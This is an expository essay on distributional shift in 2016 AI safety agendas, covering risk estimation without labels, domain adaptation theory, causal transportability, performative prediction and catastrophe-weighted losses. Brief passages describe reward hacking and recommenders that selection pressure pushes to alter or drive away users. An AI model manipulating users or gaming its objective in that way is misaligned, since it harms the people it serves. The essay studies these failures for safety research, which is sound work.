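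The agenda cites three works for Hansen's method, and one appears to be a mistake. Entry 123 in its bibliography is "Networks and economic life" by Walter W. Powell and Laurel Smith-Doerr, from a 1994 handbook of economic sociology. Steinhardt and Liang's paper, which appeared in the same month and shares an author with the agenda, cites the same two works by Hansen alongside a different Powell work from 1994, James L. Powell's chapter on semiparametric models in the *Handbook of Econometrics*. This chapter fits the context because "semiparametric" is an older name for a partially specified model. Powell (1994) describes a semiparametric model as one with a definite form for some component, usually the relation between the variables, and only weak restrictions on the rest, usually the errors.

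Machine learning researchers had already borrowed the method of moments, mostly to avoid hard optimization problems. Amodei and colleagues thought it had other uses, but they wondered whether partially specified models would ever work outside simple situations.

### Estimating error without labels

To recognize its own failures, a system only needs to estimate how often it is wrong. In 2010 Pinar Donmez and colleagues named this problem unsupervised risk estimation. The task is to estimate a given model's risk from unlabelled data from p*. This suited the agenda's aim of recognizing failure even where good predictions are impossible.

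The basic method goes back to Philip Dawid and Allan Skene, who showed in 1979 how to estimate the error rates of several observers when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose that three programs sort cases into two classes, that each is equally accurate on both classes, and that their errors are independent. Programs i and j, with accuracies aᵢ and aⱼ, agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability aᵢaⱼ + (1 − aᵢ)(1 − aⱼ). If bᵢ = 2aᵢ − 1, which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy, this becomes

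agreement = (1 + bᵢbⱼ)/2

Suppose programs 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66% of the time, and 2 and 3 agree 62% of the time. Then b₁b₂ = 0.48, b₁b₃ = 0.32 and b₂b₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives b₁² = 0.64, so b₁ = 0.8, and then b₂ = 0.6 and b₃ = 0.4. The accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%.

The equations have a second solution with all the signs reversed, in which the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. Steinhardt and Liang illustrate this ambiguity with a program that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1. If people swapped the meanings of the two digits, unlabelled images would look the same. Steinhardt and Liang's method assumes the labelling that makes the model look best, which is right as long as the model is better than chance in the relevant sense.

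Shared errors are a worse problem. If three vision systems fail together in the dark, like the robot's planner and its safety check, and report every route as clear, they agree every time. Each product is then 1 and the estimated accuracy is 100%, even if half of the routes are blocked. Partial overlap also distorts the estimates. If all three fail together on one case in ten and behave as before on the rest, their true accuracies fall to 81%, 72% and 63%. But their agreement rates rise to 76.6%, 69.4% and 65.8%, which raises the estimated accuracies to 90.4%, 82.9% and 74.0%. Three agreement rates are just enough to find three accuracies, leaving none to test the assumption that errors are independent. Four systems would have six agreement rates and four accuracies, so the data could sometimes show that the assumption is false.

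Steinhardt and Liang extended the method from counts of errors to losses that depend on confidence, such as the log loss, which is large when a model gives the right answer a low probability. They assume that the input divides into three "views" that are independent given the correct output, and that the loss is a sum with one term for each view. If f₁ and f₂ are the terms for two of the views, independence gives the moment condition E[f₁f₂|y] = E[f₁|y] E[f₂|y]. They use such conditions to estimate the risk without assuming covariate shift or a well-specified model, and without limiting how far p* is from p₀. The number of unlabelled examples required grows roughly with the cube of the number of classes and does not depend on the dimension of the input.

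They tested the method on images built to satisfy the assumption. For each image they chose a digit, took three random pictures of it from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and interleaved them so that each picture supplied every third pixel. They trained a classifier on 10,000 such images and then applied it to images they had dimmed unevenly, to varying degrees. The method estimated the risk accurately from 10,000 unlabelled test images. They also used it to retrain the classifier without new labels. The retrained classifier did worse than the original when the dimming was slight, but far better when the dimming was strong, and nearly matched a classifier trained on the test distribution. With only 300 labelled images to start from, it generally did well but was less consistent.

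These results show that the algorithm works when three independent views exist, but not that real data have such views. Steinhardt and Liang call the three-view assumption the most restrictive part of their framework. They leave open whether one could still estimate the risk if the views were partly dependent.

Later researchers kept the goal but mostly replaced the theory with rules of thumb. *Suitability Filter* (2025) notes that the problem is now also called AutoEval, short for automatic model evaluation. The bibliography of *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) lists about ten methods published since 2020, including one that Steinhardt co-wrote and one that relies on agreement between neural networks. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), the task is still very hard. Neural networks are hard to model rigorously, so existing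 methods depend mainly on patterns that researchers have noticed in model outputs. These methods also use only evidence from the model being tested, whose outputs become less trustworthy under distributional shift.

### Counterfactuals and contracts

Amodei and colleagues add two general ways of thinking about these methods. One is counterfactual reasoning, the study of what would have happened if the world had been different. They treat distributional shift as one such difference. They trace the subject back to Jerzy Neyman's 1923 work on agricultural experiments and also cite a more recent application to online advertising. Suppose a website shows advertisement A to a random 90% of visitors and B to the rest, and its owners want to know what an even split would have earned. They can weight the records for A by 0.5/0.9 and those for B by 0.5/0.1. This avoids the two main difficulties of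 importance weighting, because the owners' own program set the probabilities and random assignment makes the two groups of visitors comparable. Most distributional shifts lack both advantages, and Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that much work remained before such techniques could handle complex settings.

The other idea, machine learning with contracts, comes from software engineering. A sorting program's contract is that, given any list of numbers, it returns the same numbers in order. Léon Bottou, a machine learning researcher, challenged his field in a 2015 talk to build learned systems with such contracts. Most learned systems have only an implicit contract, that they work if the training and test distributions are identical. Amodei and colleagues call this condition difficult to check and rare in practice, and they want weaker conditions that are easier to reason about. Steinhardt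 and Liang present their theorem as a contract that, given three independent views, guarantees an error estimate close to the true error. Conformal prediction offers another contract, that the set of answers it outputs contains the right one with a chosen probability.

Some contracts cover actions instead of predictions. In reachability analysis, a technique from control theory, a system may do whatever improves its performance as long as a known cautious policy could still bring it back to safety. For instance, a drone could fly any route from which it can still reach a landing site. In model repair, engineers alter a trained model until it has a required safety property.

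A contract protects a user who can tell whether its condition holds. Anyone can check whether a sorting program's input is a list of numbers, but it is much harder to verify that views are independent. Many guarantees also still depend on matching distributions. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a way to calibrate language models without labels, but its guarantee no longer holds if the calibration and test data come from different distributions. The method still worked fairly well when the language changed. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' raw probabilities. But this was measured on particular datasets, and similar results are not guaranteed on others.

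### Training on many distributions

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reports that one of its authors had found that speech recognizers trained on several distributions also worked well on new ones. It cites the 2015 paper on Deep Speech 2, whose first author, Dario Amodei, also co-wrote the agenda.

Machine learning researchers call a formal version of this problem domain generalization. A program learns from several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and is tested on a domain it has never seen. By 2020 dozens of algorithms looked for features common to all the training domains. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test that compares these algorithms with ordinary training, which pools the domains and minimizes the average loss. The experiments covered nine methods and seven image datasets,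 with 45,900 trained networks. One of the nine was Invariant Risk Minimization, a 2019 method that tries to find causal relations by looking for what stays the same across domains. Ordinary training, carefully done, matched or beat everything else. On a dataset of art, cartoons, photographs and sketches, it averaged 85.7% on the unseen domain, compared with 84.5% for the best published method.

Part of the gain over published results probably came from larger networks and from varying the training images, for example by flipping them or changing their colors. Ordinary training still got about a third of the images from unseen domains wrong on a dataset of household and office objects. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that even choosing a method's settings requires an assumption about how the new domain relates to the old ones, and that many papers had left this assumption unstated.

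Collecting more varied data worked better than inventing algorithms. The Deep Speech 2 team had reported an error rate of 5.3% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, where humans got 5.8% of the words wrong, and suspected that general-purpose systems had little room left to improve on clean read speech. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, point out that the best error rate had since fallen to 1.4%, yet systems trained on LibriSpeech still made about twice as many errors as a human on other recordings. They explain this by the fact that people take such a test without having trained on that dataset, while the machines have trained on little else. They trained a recognizer called Whisper on 680,000 hours of internet audio covering many speakers, languages and recording conditions, and tested it only on datasets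 it had not trained on. On datasets other than LibriSpeech, it made 55.2% fewer errors on average than a comparable system trained on LibriSpeech.

*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) attributes Whisper's resistance to noise and unfamiliar accents to the scale and variety of its training data. Such training leaves fewer inputs that are new to the model, but it helps less with those that remain difficult. In *Adopting Whisper for Confidence Estimation* (2025), Aggarwal, Nair and colleagues measured the large version of Whisper's error rate as 2.6% on clean LibriSpeech recordings and 25.5% on CHiME-6, a set of dinner-party conversations. Amodei and colleagues had foreseen this limit, and wrote that developers who train on many distributions should still test on very different ones and detect inputs that are too unlike the training data.

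### What became of the speech experiment

The agenda proposed testing calibration on noisy and accented speech, and for training data it cited a dataset of people reading from the *Wall Street Journal*. Whisper, a later recognizer, was trained on data that already include noise and accents, but the question of whether a recognizer's confidence matches its accuracy remained.

Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, came close to running the noise half of the experiment. They played 400 sentences to a medium-sized version of Whisper at 29 levels of noise, then discarded obviously invented transcripts. Word errors began to climb quickly when the noise was as powerful as the speech, but calibration held until the noise was three to ten times as powerful. Between these points, Whisper made many errors but gave them suitably low confidence,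 as the agenda had asked. In heavier noise, 10% to 20% of the words and word fragments it produced were silent failures, meaning they were wrong but had a confidence above 70%.

Huo and colleagues then added a small network that finds likely cases of overconfidence and lowers their confidence scores. In heavy noise, this cut the calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036 and the share of confident errors from 11.1% to 6.6%. The network does not change the transcripts, so it meets the agenda's condition that performance on the original data must not suffer. But they trained it on noise generated the same way as the test noise, so the result does not show whether it would work on noise its developers had not expected, which was the point of the original proposal.

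Aggarwal and colleagues retrained a copy of Whisper on 1,700 hours of English speech to give each word in a transcript a confidence score, then tested it on eight less familiar datasets, three of them in other languages. On the dinner party recordings, a correct word received a higher score than an incorrect one 90% of the time, compared with 69% for Whisper's own probabilities. Such scores rank words well from most to least doubtful, but they may still be badly calibrated, in which case the right threshold for asking a human would differ between datasets.

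The agenda also suggested that a system able to estimate its performance on new data might be able to adapt to that data. Adaptation can do harm, however, when the estimates are bad. *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards* (2026) found that the smallest version of Whisper was often wrong on the 100 noisy recordings where it was most confident. An adaptation method that relies heavily on the model's confidence raised the word error rate on these recordings to 122%. The rate can exceed 100% because invented words count as errors. The paper's own method instead uses other models to judge the transcripts.

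Amodei and colleagues wanted a single method that would estimate performance on new distributions in speech, text and vision. Common fixes for poor calibration still fail in vision when developers have only clean data to tune them on. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested three fixes on models that classify satellite images. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidence scores by one factor, left the calibration error on cloudy images at 0.40. Combining several models helped somewhat. A method based on Gaussian processes, which tend to become less certain far from their training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud.

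## The earlier results the agendas left out

The bibliography of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has 170 entries, including Shimodaira's paper and the 2009 volume on dataset shift. It contains nothing by James Heckman, although the agenda draws on econometrics for its partially specified models. It also lacks the theorems that Shai Ben-David and others had been proving since 2006 about when a model trained on one distribution can work on another. It omits C. K. Chow's 1970 rule for when a classifier should decline to answer, work on open-set recognition (spotting inputs of a kind absent from training), and several results on causality under shift. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a full review "would necessitate a paper in itself" and that they would describe only a few illustrative approaches.

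Taylor and colleagues cite none of these works either, and they also omit Shimodaira's paper and the 2009 volume. They say they spend less time than Amodei and colleagues on existing research programs and more on new directions.

*Concrete Problems* cites some relevant works, but without discussion or in connection with another problem. A 2010 paper on the security of machine learning appears only in a list of related topics. A method for training a neural network not to distinguish between two distributions appears under reward hacking, as a way to stop an agent from learning how its reward is generated. A paper on how errors build up when a program imitates a person appears only under safe exploration. *Concrete Problems* describes its review as incomplete, so a gap matters if the missing result would have changed the argument.

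### A bound on the error in use

Domain adaptation is the task of learning to do well on one distribution, the target, mainly from labelled data drawn from another, the source. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on the source will do well on the target. They had published a first version of their answer in 2006, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*. With p₀ as the source and p* as the target, the answer for a classifier h is

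error of h on p* ≤ error of h on p₀ + ½ d(p₀, p*) + λ

A held-out test measures the first term. The second, ½d, depends on how often two rules disagree on inputs from p₀ and how often they disagree on inputs from p*. It is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of rules that the learning method could have chosen. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two distributions that any single one of those rules achieves.

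Suppose the learning method can choose only between the brightness rule and the shape rule from the tank story. Neither makes an error on the training pictures, so they never disagree there. In use, where half of each army's tanks appear in sunshine, they disagree on half the pictures, so ½d is 50%. The shape rule is right everywhere, so λ is 0. The bound is therefore 50%, which is the brightness rule's error rate in use. These disagreements can be counted without knowing whose tanks are in the pictures.

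To prove the bound, let h* be the rule with the lowest combined error in training and in use. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most ½d more often in use than in training. In training, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. So the error of h in use is at most its error in training, plus ½d, plus λ, the combined error of h*.

The second term in Ben-David's theorem, ½d, connects the two agendas because it measures a change of distribution by how much disagreement the change creates between rules. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system to ask for help when plausible rules disagree, while Amodei and colleagues wanted it to notice a change of distribution. The theorem would have given some support to MIRI's claim that the technical challenge is the same, though ½d covers every pair of rules in the class, including those the training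 data have already ruled out.

λ is difficult to estimate because developers need labels from p* to do it. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that developers train on many people's mail and then adapt for a new user. Suppose the new user receives the same mix of mail, so d is 0, but wants to keep the newsletters, which make up 30% of the mail and which everyone else marks as spam. No filter can classify the newsletters correctly for both the new user and the old ones, so λ is at least 30%. A filter with an error rate of 2% for the old users has an error rate of 28% to 32% for the new one, and unlabelled mail would not reveal this. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough labels from p* would not need to adapt a source classifier at all. In their own experiments, they treated λ as negligible.

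In those experiments, a classifier trained on Amazon reviews of other products, such as books and kitchenware, had to sort clothing reviews into positive and negative. To estimate the divergence, the researchers trained a second classifier to tell the source reviews from the clothing reviews, since it does better the further apart the two are. Errors on clothing rose with this estimated distance, as the theorem suggests. But the estimates gave no useful guarantee about the error rate. For books and DVDs, the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate expected from random guessing. The researchers also left out a correction for estimating the divergence from a limited sample. With 5,000 unlabelled reviews and 95% confidence, that correction is about 9.7, whereas an error rate cannot exceed 1.

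A related theorem in the same paper covers the case where developers have some labels from the target. If the divergence is close to the one in these experiments, the theorem implies that once developers have 3,130 labelled target reviews, no amount of source data helps.

The bound also covers only the error rate, and a model can fail in other ways. The cancer model described earlier is wrong about 10% of patients at the clinic. For the general practice, the bound is 69%, the sum of the 10% error at the clinic, a 39-point gap in how often shadows appear, and a λ of 20%. The true error rate at the practice is also 10%, but a positive result is much less reliable there than at the clinic, and no bound on the error rate can show this.

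Amodei and colleagues had objected to assuming covariate shift because the assumption is untestable. Ben-David's theorem does not assume covariate shift, but it is useful only if λ is small, which is equally untestable without labels. The theorem would have strengthened their argument and provided a natural starting point for their proposal that researchers design models that can estimate bounds on their own performance on new distributions.

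### Shifts that no method can handle

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben David, Lu and colleagues studied three assumptions: that the inputs from the two distributions are similar, that some rule in the class does well on both, and that covariate shift holds. They proved that if either of the first two fails, the other two assumptions cannot guarantee success for any algorithm that is given no labels from the target. According to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020), the error can then be above one half, which is worse than tossing a coin, with a probability above one half.

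The cleaning robot's encounter with dogs shows why training and deployment inputs must be similar. Suppose its owners want dogs washed in one world but not in another. As in Ben-David's example of a new region with the opposite label, covariate shift holds in both worlds, and λ is 0 if the robot's class contains both rules. The available data are also the same, so any algorithm behaves the same way in both. If it washes 30% of the dogs, it is wrong about 30% of them in the world where owners don't want dogs washed and 70% in the other. Whatever share it washes, it is wrong about at least half the dogs in at least one world.

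The need for a good joint rule is less obvious. Suppose a company knows that solar panels pay for themselves at the 100 even-numbered houses on a street, whose roofs face south, and wants to predict whether they will at the 100 odd-numbered houses opposite, whose roofs face north. Its model can only learn rules of the form "panels pay for themselves up to house number t". Such rules cannot separate odd from even houses, and any two of them disagree almost equally often on the two sides of the street, so ½d is only 1%. The model learns that panels always pay for themselves, which is correct for every even-numbered house but wrong for every odd-numbered one.

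The second case is more worrying for safety because the solar model fails without any visible sign, and an alarm based on the divergence would not go off. A robot can at least detect that it has never seen a dog before, which is the kind of recognition both agendas call for.

Amodei and colleagues call covariate shift a "very strong" assumption, whereas the abstract of the impossibility theorems calls it "rather weak". Both descriptions are reasonable, since the assumption often fails in practice and guarantees little even when it holds. Amodei and colleagues allow for this by pairing covariate shift with a further condition, either that p₀ and p* are close or that the model is well-specified. But they present the limits of importance weighting mainly as variance, which more data would reduce. The theorems include a worse result. Two tasks can look identical in the available data, yet reweighting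 the training examples can help greatly in one and do great harm in the other.

In 2012, Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, added that the task can remain hard even under very strong assumptions, including that a small class contains a perfect rule for the target. The number of examples needed then grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. However, most of these examples can be unlabelled ones from the target, which are often easy to obtain. These results were known in the field. *PAC-Bayesian Theorems for Domain Adaptation with Specialization to Linear Classifiers* (2015) cites both papers for the statement that adaptation can be impossible even under strong assumptions. Citing them would have given the agenda a proof that some shifts make every algorithm fail, and so a better reason to put recognizing failure ahead of good performance.

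In 2014, Hana Ajakan and others turned the divergence term into an algorithm by training a neural network to represent its inputs so that a second network could not tell source from target. Amodei and colleagues mention this method under reward hacking. It reduces the divergence but can increase λ. If the representation of the cancer scans has the same distribution at the clinic and at the practice, the model must diagnose cancer equally often at both. Half the clinic's patients have cancer, so a model that makes no errors there must also diagnose it in 50% of patients at the practice. Only 1% of those patients have it, so the model is wrong about at least 49% of them. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* later showed by counterexample that such a representation and a low source error do not guarantee a low target error. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution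 Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls algorithms of this kind "fundamentally flawed" when the frequencies of the labels differ.

### Selection and causes

Heckman's 1979 paper on sample selection bias deals with a case that importance weighting cannot fix. Suppose employers offer half the women with a certain education 10 dollars an hour and the other half 20, and those offered 10 stay at home. Wage data show an average of 20 dollars for this education, though the average offer is 15. Weighting the data by education does not help, because whether a woman appears in the data depends on the wage she was offered. Heckman added an equation for whether a person works and used it to correct the wage equation. Researchers usually include a factor in the added equation that affects the decision to work but not the wage, such as having small children.

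Bianca Zadrozny brought selection bias into machine learning in 2004 and treated the easier case, where selection depends only on the inputs. If a hospital enrols one in two heavy smokers and one in twenty other people, each smoker in its data should count as 2 and each other person as 20. This is importance weighting again, but the hospital controls the procedure that determines the weights, so nobody has to estimate p₀ and p*. Both authors would have given the agendas the idea of modelling how the data were collected. Developers often know this, whereas they can only guess at what stays constant between p₀ and p*.

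The missing work on causality bears more directly on the agenda's argument. Amodei and colleagues suggest that distributional shift is a particular kind of counterfactual, and they cite a survey by Judea Pearl. They don't mention that Pearl and Elias Bareinboim had been developing a theory along these lines since 2011, under the name transportability. Suppose that a drug helps 60% of people under 60 and 30% of older people. A trial in a city where 80% of patients are under 60 finds that it helps 54%. In a city where only half are, it should help 45%:

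P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

Here do(x) means that doctors give the drug, y is the result, z is the age group, and the star marks the second city. The formula is right if the cities differ only in age. Pearl and Bareinboim draw a causal diagram and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two places. An algorithm then either derives a formula for applying the result to the second city or shows that the available data cannot determine the drug's effect there. The second outcome is a principled reason to abstain, which would have been useful to an agenda about recognizing one's ignorance. However, the method requires somebody to know the causal diagram already, which is difficult for images or speech.

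The agendas also left out two works by Bernhard Schölkopf, Jonas Peters and their co-authors. In 2012 they argued that covariate shift is plausible when a model predicts an effect from its cause, because the mechanism that produces the effect is independent of how the cause is distributed. They also argued that semi-supervised learning cannot be expected to help in that direction, since the inputs alone carry no information about the mechanism. Citing this argument would have added a causal explanation to the agenda's five citations on how semi-supervised learning can go wrong. It would also have given developers a way to argue for or against covariate shift, which they cannot test without labels.

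Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen later used data from several environments. Their method, which appeared as a preprint in 2015 and in a journal in 2016, looks for sets of inputs whose relation to the output is the same in every environment. In the cancer examples, it would reject the shadow on the scan, because the share of patients with a shadow who have cancer differs between the clinic and the practice. It could accept smoking habits if the risk of cancer at each level of smoking were the same in both places. Under the method's assumptions, every input common to all the accepted sets is a true cause, with a chosen probability such as 95%.

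Amodei and colleagues propose training on several distributions in the hope that the model will then work on a new one. Peters and his co-authors replaced that hope with a statistical test, though the test may identify no causes if there are too few environments. Dietterich and Varshney both recommended causal models in the same year, so the idea was available. Its practical value for neural networks is less certain, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz later found that ordinary training did as well as Invariant Risk Minimization, a method with the same aim.

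### Falling back to a guess

In 2014, Anqi Liu and Brian Ziebart published a method that comes close to what *Concrete Problems* calls for in a speech recognizer. They assume that an adversary chooses the labels in deployment, making them as hard to predict as possible while keeping them consistent with certain averages from the training data. The best defence is to multiply the model's log-odds for each answer by p₀(x)/p*(x), the inverse of the importance weight.

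In the speech example, a noisy recording had an importance weight of 20, so the ratio is 0.05. If the recognizer is choosing between two words with a score that would give 90% confidence at a ratio of 1, its confidence on a noisy recording is only 53%. For an input that never occurs in training, the ratio is 0 and the confidence is 50%, which is a guess. Varshney complained that classifiers are often most confident far from their training data, whereas a model of this kind is least confident there.

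The method still assumes covariate shift, and developers have to estimate the ratio. When inputs have many features and p₀ and p* barely overlap, the ratio is close to 0 for almost every input the model receives in use, and its predictions are almost completely uncertain. Even so, of the omitted results, this one would have contributed most to the agenda's technical review. The method is a partially specified model, since it fixes a few averages and assumes the worst about the rest. Amodei and colleagues asked whether such models can do more than make conservative predictions in simple situations. This one had already been published, and its conservative predictions served their second aim.

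### Shift that a system causes itself

An agent's actions affect what it sees next, so p* depends partly on the agent. Amodei and colleagues remark in their overview that distributional shift becomes more complex in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by acting, but the formal statement of the problem in *Concrete Problems* treats p* as independent of the model.

Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell had dealt with distributional shift in 2011. Suppose that a program learns to drive by copying a person, and that it makes a mistake at one step in 1,000 in the positions the person got into. A mistake puts the car slightly off course, in a position that the person's data do not cover. In the worst case, the program then makes a mistake at every remaining step. Over 100 steps, the expected number of mistakes is 4.9, compared with 0.1 if each step were independent. Over 200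 steps, it is 18.8, compared with 0.2, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the mistakes. In general, a program with an error rate of ε in the person's positions can have a cost up to T²ε higher than the person's over T steps.

Their remedy was to let the program drive, ask the expert what to do in the positions it reaches, add the answers to the training data and train again. Under suitable conditions, the extra loss then grows only in proportion to T. The agenda assumes that labels from p* are scarce, and this method obtains them by running the system under an expert's supervision.

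Amodei and colleagues cite the paper when they recommend human demonstrations as a way to avoid dangerous exploration. They suggest that a small set of demonstrations could produce a baseline policy from which the agent strays only a little. They do not mention that errors in such a policy can compound, which is the paper's main subject. This omission does affect their argument, because the safety measure they propose itself involves a distributional shift. Taylor and colleagues cite the paper as an example of the state of the art in imitating people, and they do not mention compounding errors there either.

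The Institute's agenda is more explicit about shift caused by other people's reactions. In its example, the Soviets disguise their tanks only "(imperfectly)", yet the guarantees of standard active learning no longer hold. If a disguise leaves some trace, a rule that separates the two armies still exists, and a cautious learner might find it by asking questions. A perfect disguise would change p(y|x) itself, and no classifier could succeed from the picture alone. Taylor and colleagues compare the tanks to spam, point to research on adversarial machine learning, and expect that applying it to active learning will take a fair amount of work.

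Research on spam filters had gone further than either agenda reports. In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi, Pedro Domingos and others described filtering as a game between the spammer and the filter's designers. Suppose a filter blocks any message that scores 5 points or more, and each harmless word a spammer adds takes off 1 point. A message with 6 points gets through if the spammer adds two words. If the spammer can afford only two, the designers can predict which messages will change and how, and choose a filter that works on the changed messages. They can thus derive the otherwise unknown test distribution, p*, from the spammer's costs, though the method works only as well as their estimate of those costs.

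*Concrete Problems* discusses one kind of change that a system causes itself, again under reward hacking. An algorithm that shows popular advertisements in larger type makes them more popular, until clicks no longer indicate which advertisements are useful. Amodei and colleagues describe this as a fault in the objective. It is also a distributional shift, because the algorithm learned from clicks on advertisements of one size and now receives clicks on advertisements of another size.

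David Krueger and Shane Legg, who both gave feedback on *Concrete Problems*, later took up the connection between incentives and shift. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, considers systems such as content recommenders, which can change their users' tastes or drive some users away. Training a recommender to do well each day doesn't reward it for changing tomorrow's users. But suppose an outer process tries several recommenders for a month each and keeps the most accurate. One that bores unpredictable users until they leave may be less accurate at first but the most accurate by the end of the month. The outer process then selects for causing the shift, though nobody made that an objective. Krueger and colleagues built a simple environment to test for such hidden incentives, showed that they can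 lead to unwanted behavior, and proposed a way to reduce the effect. Results from a toy environment show that the mechanism is possible, but not how often it operates in real recommenders.

In 2020, Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and others named the general subject performative prediction. They replaced p* with a distribution D(θ) that depends on the settings θ of the model in use. Suppose a trip takes 40 minutes when a navigation app predicts nothing, and each minute the app predicts deters enough drivers to shorten the trip by half a minute. The app first predicts 40 minutes, and the trip takes 20. After retraining it predicts 20, and the trip takes 30. The next predictions are 30, 25 and 27.5, and they eventually settle near 26.7, where they are correct. If each predicted minute shortened the trip by more than a minute, the swings would grow with every round. Perdomo and his colleagues proved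 that repeated retraining settles when the data respond weakly enough to the model, and that the limit depends on the shape of the loss function. Above that limit, even a full set of fresh labels from p* may not help, because retraining on them changes p* again.

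## Weighing failures by their cost

An error rate counts every error equally, whereas a stakes-sensitive measure of failure weights each error by the harm it does.

Suppose a delivery robot makes one decision at every junction. At ordinary junctions it takes a wrong turn 5% of the time, which wastes a few minutes and counts as a loss of 1. One junction in 1,000 has a level crossing. The robot's training included no crossings, so it always drives onto the tracks, which counts as a loss of 1,000. Its accuracy is 94.9%, barely below the 95% it would have on a route without crossings. But its expected loss is 1.05 per junction, with 0.05 from wrong turns and 1, or about 95% of the total, from crossings.

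A developer who looks only at accuracy will make bad choices. Halving the wrong turns raises accuracy to 97.4% but cuts the loss by only 2%. A version that handles every crossing safely but takes twice as many wrong turns has an accuracy of 90%, yet its loss is less than a tenth of the original robot's. A distributional shift can also be hard to detect from accuracy alone. If the company moves the original robot to a town where one junction in 100 has a crossing, accuracy falls by less than a percentage point, while the expected loss rises almost tenfold, to 10.05.

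### Harm in the agendas of 2016

Amodei and colleagues define accidents as harmful, so a harmless error doesn't count as one. They also say that greater autonomy can increase harm. A system that only makes recommendations can usually do limited damage because a person decides what to do with its output, but a system that controls an industrial process acts directly, and people may be unable to correct or oversee it. Their formal goal for distributional shift, that a model should often perform well on p*, doesn't account for the severity of errors, so a robot with 94.9% accuracy could meet it. They do consider severity in their section on safe exploration, which lists ways to train an agent to avoid rare disasters. Developers can optimize the worst case, keep the probability of very bad results low, or penalize variation in performance. Nobody had yet tested these methods with deep neural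 networks.

Taylor and colleagues aim for "zero significant mistakes", a standard that allows minor ones. A robot could take wrong turns and still meet it, but not if it drove onto the tracks even once. The simplest form of KWIK learning, their precedent, works like the tank classifier that kept both rules and asked a human whenever they disagreed. Each reply eliminates at least one rule, so a learner that starts with 100 rules asks at most 99 questions and makes no mistakes, even if the inputs change. This guarantee holds only if the right rule is among the 100. Taylor and colleagues add that efficient versions exist only for simple sets of rules. One variant can still work when the right rule is missing, but the number of questions may then grow exponentially with the number of input features.

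Varshney makes costs most explicit by defining safety as the reduction of both risk and uncertainty, a definition he takes from Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson's work on engineering safety. He counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold, which would probably exclude the robot's wrong turns. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. Uncertainty is epistemic when the probabilities are unknown but more information could in principle reveal them. Standard training addresses only risk. Varshney adds that the usual loss functions measure an abstract distance between prediction and truth, not loss of life or health.

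He also doubts that an average is the right measure for a system that makes few decisions. Over 100 junctions, the robot's expected loss is 105, but no actual trip has a loss near that. There is a 90% chance that the robot meets no crossing and loses about 5, and a 10% chance that it meets at least one and loses 1,000 or more.

Varshney thinks that applications where mistakes do serious harm also tend to involve high uncertainty. Developers of a medical or sentencing model often have unrepresentative data and make few predictions, while a news site can test its choice of top story on millions of clicks. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, he and Homa Alemzadeh extend the argument to machines such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, which face too many possible outcomes for training data to cover. They also observe that society decides how much harm is acceptable and accepts far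 more deaths on the roads than in commercial aircraft.

### Learning with catastrophes

In May 2016, a month before *Concrete Problems*, Christiano published *Learning with Catastrophes*, a post that separates catastrophes from other errors altogether. He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. His example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles an hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian.

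In his model, an agent acts over a series of episodes, each of which produces a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, a judge can mark any transcript as catastrophic. The transcript can be invented, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the world. The judge should mark a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in response to plausible observations. In real use there is no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as complete failure. He describes a learning method by its probability of causing a catastrophe and its total reward if none occurs. The goal is to get as much reward as the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

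A simpler approach would be to give catastrophes a very large cost. *Online Learning 3: Adversarial Bandit Learning with Catastrophes* explains the problem with doing this in systems that learn as they act: their standard guarantees often weaken in proportion to the range of possible costs. For example, suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between two strategies, and each choice costs between 0 and 1. Over 10,000 choices, one such guarantee limits the learner's expected total cost to at most 59 more than that of the better strategy. If a catastrophe costs 1,000, the limit rises to about 59,000, which is enough to allow 59 catastrophes.

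Christiano's model does not assume that training and use have the same distribution. Before each episode, his basic procedure searches all possible environments and adds the transcript of any catastrophe the agent causes to the training data, with a reward of −1. For the delivery robot, this search would produce a level crossing before the robot reached a real one. But the search takes exponentially long, so Christiano suggests replacing it with a second program that controls a simulated environment and earns a reward for provoking catastrophes. He sees serious problems with this and does not think it can work on its own. For example, if the second program never generates a level crossing, the robot will pass every round and still drive onto the tracks.

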